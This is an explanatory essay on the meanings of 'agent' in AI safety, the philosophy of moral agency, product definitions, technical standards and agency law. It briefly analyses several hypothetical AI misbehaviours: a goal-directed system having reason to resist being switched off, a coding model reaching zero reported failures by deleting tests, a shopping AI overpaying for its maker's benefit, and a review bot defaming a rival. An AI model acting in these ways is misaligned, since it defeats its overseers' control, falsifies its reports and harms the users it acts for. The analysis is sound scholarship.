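The term "utility maximizer" also shifts meaning here. In the sense the theorem supports, every possible policy counts as a utility maximizer. The danger comes from a much narrower group, systems whose goals concern future outcomes. Shah disputes only the claim that intelligence by itself makes a system goal-directed. He treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems separately.

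*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to allow only simple utility functions that score outcomes. Suppose a system earns a point for each ten-minute step that ends with the room between 19 and 21 °C. Only a tiny share of the possible sequences now earns the maximum score, and leaving the heater off all day in cold weather isn't one of them. A cold front will therefore disprove the claim that the heater's timer maximizes this function.

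Simple goals over outcomes therefore constrain behavior, and Bostrom's argument applies again to systems that have them. A system that earns points for every warm day over the next ten years loses thousands of points if someone switches it off tomorrow. The theorem can't show that a particular machine has such a goal, but facts about its training might. Developers often train models by rewarding finished tasks, which favors policies that get results over ones that go around in circles.

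Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues for a pressure toward goal-directed behavior, which is a weaker claim than a proof of it. For example, a system that has some goals and many pointless habits may notice that the habits get in the way of the goals. If it can change itself, it has a reason to drop them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts Shah's point that coherence is consistent with any behavior, then discusses how systems would change as they became more coherent. But this kind of pressure doesn't apply to a thermostat, which can't notice whether its habits get in the way of anything.

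### Moral agents without minds

"Moral agent" has a broad and a narrow sense as well. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They set three conditions for being an agent:

- *interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- *autonomy*: it can also change its state without a stimulus;
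- *adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. An ordinary thermostat is not a moral agent because it is neither autonomous nor adaptable. A hospital thermostat that monitored patients' well-being and revised its own rules would be one, and it would be morally good as long as their well-being stayed within an agreed margin of its target level.

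Whether something meets the conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position and holds colored beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each move, then removes the beads for Menace's moves after a loss or adds more of them after a draw or a win. Someone who watches one game sees no adaptation, but over a whole tournament they would see Menace learn, and could call it an agent. Someone who can also see inside the boxes finds only a fixed rule for moving beads, and at that level Menace isn't an agent.

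Floridi and Sanders separate being the source of a harm from deserving blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog, which thinks it is playing a game, can be the source of something good without being responsible for it. They would deal with a harmful program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, and they agree that scolding it would be silly. Calling a machine a "moral agent" in this sense means that it can be a source of good or harm, so it doesn't follow that its manufacturer is free of responsibility.

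### Johnson's landmine

In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson agrees that computers matter morally but denies that they are moral agents. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions: an agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act; it does something outwardly; its inner states cause what it does; what it does has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. In her view, computers can meet the last four conditions but not the first, because they have no mental states and, even if they did, would have no intention to act that arises from freedom.

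Johnson argues that computers still differ from natural objects because people designed them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody intended to kill that child, and no one else was there when it happened. But the mine exploded because its designers built it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose to put it in that field. Johnson concludes that the designer, the device and the user act together, and that we should evaluate all three. She says the same of a program that spreads a computer worm and learns better ways to break into machines as it goes. If its makers can't predict what it will learn, they are taking a risk, and their ignorance doesn't excuse them.

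The landmine example is a convincing answer to anyone who would blame the device alone, but Johnson's argument about freedom is weaker. She says we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability is like a person's in the morally relevant way. That supports suspending judgment about future machines, yet she concludes that they can never be moral agents by themselves. List offers a test that doesn't depend on resolving this uncertainty. Judges distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker by asking whether the person chose and controlled the act, without deciding whether anyone can break the laws of nature. In principle, we could ask whether a machine chose and controlled what it did.

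Neither side thinks that today's machines deserve blame, so they disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. They mainly dispute whether to consider a machine separately from the people around it. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, reply to Floridi and Sanders and reject separating computer systems from their designers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) looks at the same dispute from the designer's side. If a fixed table controls everything a system does, its designer bears full responsibility. The extent of the designer's responsibility is harder to determine when a system can rewrite its own program, and courts have to settle such cases regardless of what philosophers conclude.

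### Doing wrong and being wronged

Being able to do wrong is different from being able to be wronged. Philosophers call something that can be wronged a *moral patient*. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because people can wrong it but it can't wrong anyone. A company may be the reverse, because it can cheat its customers, but it is doubtful that anyone can hurt the company itself, as opposed to its staff and owners.

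Johnson and Powers note in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* that people who imagine intelligent computers as moral agents tend to think we would be reluctant to turn them off and would hold them responsible for what they do. These two ideas need separate arguments, because a machine could deserve blame without having any interest in staying on, and a machine that could suffer might deserve protection even if it never made a decision.

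A thing can be an agent under the broad definition without feeling anything or having a life that can go well or badly. Whether a language model can be wronged depends on whether it has experiences or interests, and we can't infer either from the fact that it acts toward goals.

### What we can ask about any agent

Calling something an agent in the broad sense does justify asking what it senses, what it can change, what it holds steady and when it will fail. A thermostat senses the air temperature at one spot on a wall, controls a heater and holds its own reading steady. It will therefore fail to keep the room warm enough when the weather is too cold for the heater or when a lamp warms the sensor.

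The same questions work for a language model repairing a program. It senses the text its tools return and can change any file it has permission to edit. If it keeps working until no tests fail, it is holding the number of *reported* failures at zero. We can therefore predict that it may leave a fault that no test covers, and that it could also reach zero by deleting the tests. The program would then still be broken despite a perfect report, much as a room can stay cold when a lamp beside the thermostat keeps its reading at 20 °C.

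## The word "agent" in AI products, technical standards and law

Companies that sell "AI agents" use the term much more narrowly than "anything that acts toward a goal." Standards bodies and legislators have their own definitions, and lawyers use an older sense of "agent" that has little to do with any of these. Precise wording matters more in a law than in a textbook because a few words can decide whether a company has to follow the law.

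### From stock control to shopping

The commercial sense grew out of the broad one. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes an agent in computing as software that carries out tasks with varying sophistication, and gives automatic stock ordering as an example. A program that orders paper whenever fewer than ten packs remain works much like a thermostat. Earlier agents of this kind typically did specific jobs within preset limits.

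Language models widened the range of jobs agents could do. According to Bent, researchers first added these models to existing experiments with systems that learn from reward, for example to help with planning. Later, the model itself became the agent. The older usage of "agent" continued for a while. In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* still counted Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov, among earlier agentic AI systems, although Deep Blue didn't reason in language.

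OpenAI released its first AI agent product, Operator, in January 2025. Operator ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots, which help on request, and AI agents to autopilots. A simple autopilot is also an agent in the broad sense, since it holds an aircraft's heading much as a thermostat holds a temperature.

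### What the product definitions require

Developers disagree about how much a language model has to decide for a system to count as an agent. Bent quotes two definitions from 2024. Anthropic described agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they do a task. The founder of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, required only that a system use a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning which part of the program runs next.

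Suppose a company's program uses a language model to sort incoming emails by whether they concern a bill or a fault, then forwards each to the right department. The program is an agent on LangChain's definition, because the model's output determines which branch it takes. It isn't one on Anthropic's, because a programmer set the steps in advance and the model only selects between two of them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Bent also quotes, sees a gray zone here. In his view, prompting a model once clearly doesn't make an agent, while software that plans, uses tools and works through many steps from a general instruction clearly is one.

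Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, built a single definition from documents by Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. It says that an agentic system perceives its context, plans, and uses tools to carry out many steps, with little human intervention once somebody has set its objectives. The system also operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". That last condition doesn't belong in a definition, because it excludes software that ignores its instructions and empties a bank account, which is the kind of software people most need rules about.

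The combined definition doesn't mention a language model. Osmond and Jego argue that agency comes from the loop and the tools, not from how advanced the model is. In their view, a huge model that only writes text has no agency, while a small, old one that can repeatedly change a database has a lot.

Bent's own proposal doesn't require a language model either. Under it, an agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, plan and carry out several steps to pursue its goals, and keep a record of its surroundings between interactions. The definition in Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) is the closest to those in textbooks. It defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that changes its environment in line with an objective, in a loop where its actions may lead to new percepts.

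| Definition | Needs a language model | Email sorter | Ordinary thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| LangChain, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Osmond and Jego | No | No, it doesn't plan | No, it doesn't plan |
| Bent | No | No, it doesn't plan | No, it doesn't plan |
| Riedl and Desai | No | Arguably | Yes |

A typical AI agent product therefore has a language model, tools, a task from a user and some freedom to choose its own steps, none of which the broad sense requires. A thermostat arguably has a task from a user too, since somebody sets the dial, but it can't choose how to do that task. The product definitions drop the requirement that a system sense anything physical, and few require it to keep running after the task is done. Definitions that require a language model also exclude the Go network and every animal.

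### Two thermostats and four official texts

Two thermostats show where each official definition draws the line between agents and other systems. The ordinary thermostat follows its three-line rule. The learning thermostat also uses its own readings to work out how fast the house loses heat, and so when to start heating in the morning.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define an AI agent in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) as an "automated entity" that senses its environment, responds to it and "takes actions to achieve its goals". "Automated" means only that it works without human intervention under specified conditions. An ordinary thermostat works this way, and it senses the air temperature and switches the heater in response, so whether it is an AI agent depends on what "its goals" means. If a set point counts as the thermostat's goal, the thermostat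 is an AI agent. Requiring a goal that nobody else supplied would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude a language model that books a train for a user. The same reasoning applies to a learning thermostat because the definition doesn't mention learning.

ISO/IEC set a much stricter requirement for *autonomy*. The system must be able to change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside control. Neither thermostat can do that, and neither can software that sticks to its user's task. Under this definition, much of what companies advertise as autonomous is only automated.

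The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act with some autonomy, use tools if needed, and adapt to new inputs and contexts. Adaptation is the deciding criterion for thermostats. Ordinary and learning thermostats both respond to new inputs, but only the learning thermostat changes its rule to suit a new context, such as a newly insulated loft.

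The OECD paper also separates autonomy from *agency*, which involves forming goals independently, reasoning over long periods and adapting strategically. According to a trade-press report, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper uses a thermostat as an example of something that can operate independently but can't reason about goals. The learning thermostat can't form its own goals either. But many AI agent products also take their goals from users, so it would be odd to require AI agents to have agency in this sense.

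The OECD generally uses "agentic AI" to mean several AI agents working together, so a single language model in a loop would be an AI agent but not agentic AI. Osmond and Jego object to a similar distinction made by the European Data Protection Supervisor, because one system with tools can already pursue goals on its own.

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by regulating "AI systems" and not defining agents at all. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven elements. The ordinary thermostat meets nearly all of them:

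1. *Machine-based.* Yes, if it has a chip. The Commission says AI systems must be "computationally driven", so a thermostat with a bending metal strip probably fails.
2. *Some autonomy.* Yes, because nobody has to operate the heater.
3. *Possible adaptation after deployment.* This is optional, so nothing can fail it.
4. *Objectives, explicit or implicit.* Yes, the set point.
5. *Infers how to generate outputs.* No. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and a person wrote all three lines of this rule.
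6. *Outputs such as decisions.* It switches the heater on or off, but the Commission has in mind outputs that come from inference.
7. *Influence on an environment.* Yes, it warms the room.

Whether the learning thermostat is an AI system also depends on inference, but the answer is less clear. The thermostat learns the house's rate of heat loss from data, and the European Commission counts learning from data as a technique that enables inference. But the Commission excludes systems that use machine learning to estimate parameters for established physics models, and any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Averaging a few nights' readings is a very basic rule of this kind, so this thermostat is probably not an AI system.

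A thermostat that learned by trial and error from the weather and the family's habits would have a better claim to being an AI system. The Commission lists learning from reward as an AI technique, and its examples of AI include systems that estimate energy use from smart meters, forecasts and people's behavior. But if simple averaging kept the house just as comfortable, the exclusion for basic rules would seem to cover the learning thermostat too. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* criticizes this exclusion as a strange way to leave out AI techniques. The exclusion is indeed strange, because it decides whether a device infers anything by how well a simpler device would do.

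The Commission's guidelines also exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules, which is roughly how Deep Blue worked. Deep Blue, OpenAI's example of an early agentic AI system, may therefore not be an AI system in EU law. The Go network counts as an AI system even though its policy is frozen, because it learned during training and the definition doesn't require it to adapt afterward. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

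American law defined the "electronic agent" long before AI agent products existed. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* quotes the definition in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states. The definition covers computer programs and other automated tools that start an action or answer an electronic record by themselves, "without review or action by an individual". Federal law adds the words "at the time of the action or response", according to USLegal's *Electronic Agent Law and Legal Definition*, so a program can still qualify if a person approved its rules beforehand.

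Taken literally, this covers both thermostats, since each switches on a heater without anyone reviewing the decision. That has no practical effect, because the Act is about electronic transactions and a thermostat doesn't make any. But if the owner connects the ordinary thermostat to a fuel supplier, and it orders 500 liters of heating oil whenever the tank falls below 200, it can commit its owner to pay without being any more intelligent than before. The Act's official commentary uses stock systems that reorder below a threshold as examples. According to TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, the commentary says the intention needed for a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

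Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Act and that its definition isn't limited to AI. The definition can therefore cover both the oil-buying thermostat and a language model that shops. A person may be able to cancel a purchase if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error.

| Text and term | Ordinary thermostat | Learning thermostat | What decides |
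|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, "AI agent" | Yes, if the set point is its goal | The same | "Its goals" |
| OECD, "AI agent" | Doubtful | Probably yes | Adapting to new contexts |
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | No | Depends on how it learns | Inferring how to generate outputs |
| US law, "electronic agent" | Yes, though it matters only if it makes contracts | The same | Acting without review by a person |

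### Agents who act for somebody

An electronic agent isn't an agent under agency law, which requires two people to agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. Expecting to benefit from someone's work doesn't make that person an agent. DeMott describes a case in which a company gave $8,000 to the operator of a website, who then published a damaging message about a woman. She sued both the operator and the company. The judges agreed that the operator wasn't the company's agent, because the company had no right to control what he published.

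Agency law and AI research both face the problem that nobody can write complete instructions. Riedl and Desai illustrate how the law handles this with an example. Suppose someone tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend at most $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent finds one service for $95 and another for $75. The agent may choose the more expensive one if it seems more reliable, because an agent has *implied authority* to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

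The duty of loyalty covers much of what the principal's instructions leave out. If an agent is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and gets them for $9,000, the agent can't keep the difference. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI shopping product that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and pays the higher price because the AI's maker has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai want developers to train such products to be loyal and to tell sellers whom they are buying for, because current training doesn't adequately cover either.

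Kolt raises similar questions about a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. May it use any website? When must it ask permission, and may it pass some of the work to other agents? Kolt uses economics to describe such problems and draws on agency law for principles to solve them. The usual remedies (rewards, supervision and penalties) may work poorly on software that makes decisions very fast and in ways nobody can interpret.

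Desai and Riedl (2026) conclude in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agency law is useful as a list of harms to avoid, but that applying it directly to software is a mistake. A fine can discipline a human buyer, but a better way to control software is to limit what it can do through *APIs*, the interfaces that programs use to make requests of one another. For instance, a shop's API could refuse any order over $100.

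### A malfunction is not a frolic

Confusing the two senses of "agent" can lead a company to think that it isn't responsible for its own software. Under American law, an employer may not be liable for harm that an employee causes on a "frolic", meaning while acting outside the scope of the job. Suppose a café uses an AI agent to answer customer reviews, and it falsely accuses a rival café of poisoning people. The owner might argue that the software is an agent and was on a frolic, because nobody asked it to write about rivals.

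The software is an agent only in the technical sense, so its owner can't use the rule about frolics, which applies to people, as a defense. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, explains that a program can't be a legal agent because it isn't a person with rights and obligations. A child can be a legal agent, given a minimum of ability. The law treats a program as a tool, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and a malfunction has the same consequences for its user whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

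Similarly, Air Canada was liable when its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer, as Desai and Riedl note.

DeMott wrote before language models could use tools, but more recent sources mostly agree. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) supports a Stanford white paper's argument that a machine's autonomy shouldn't by itself relieve everyone of responsibility. According to Nair, in *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Are ‘Tools, Not Persons’ Under CFAA*, a federal appeals court treated AI agents as tools and not persons under an anti-hacking law, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. That ruling concerned access to computers, so it doesn't settle who pays when an AI agent causes harm.

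### Should the broad sense have another name?

Given all these meanings, technical writers could keep "agent" for anything that acts toward a goal, or give that class another name and leave "agent" for AI products and legal use.

Bent makes a good case that the lack of an agreed meaning for "agent" causes trouble. Of two papers about "agents" at the same AI conference, one connected several language models to make medical decisions and the other trained systems to play hide and seek. Researchers have built competing tests for AI agents without agreeing on what they are testing, and policymakers have begun to cite the resulting definitions. The word's legal sense may also lead customers to expect loyalty that the product doesn't have. Desai and Riedl also warn that treating software as a human representative helps people who want to argue that it has humanlike intelligence, or even consciousness.

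Bent proposes calling something an agent only if it meets the three minimum requirements, and treating the rest as a matter of degree, or "agenticness". Bent excludes purely reactive systems and those that keep no record of their surroundings, and says that an agent's goals should adapt rather than stay fixed. A Go network that turns each position into a move fails on all these counts, as do many of the systems that reinforcement learning researchers have called agents for decades. The new definition would conflict with the meaning of the word throughout their textbooks and theorems.

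The alternatives to "agent" for the broad class aren't very good either. "Controller" suggests a set point, which the Go network doesn't have. "Goal-directed system" is clearer to outsiders, but some of the disputed definitions are meant to explain what "goal-directed" means. AI agent products are also agents in the broad sense, so a result about all agents of some kind may apply to them, and a reader could miss this if the products and the broad class had unrelated names.

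In technical writing, it seems better to keep the broad sense of "agent", define it at the start and use a longer name for the products. Readers of contracts and laws may not know the textbook definition, and a misunderstanding can cost them money, so it is safer there to describe what the software does than to rely on the word "agent". For example, a customer who reads that a program "may spend up to $100 without asking" knows what to expect from it.
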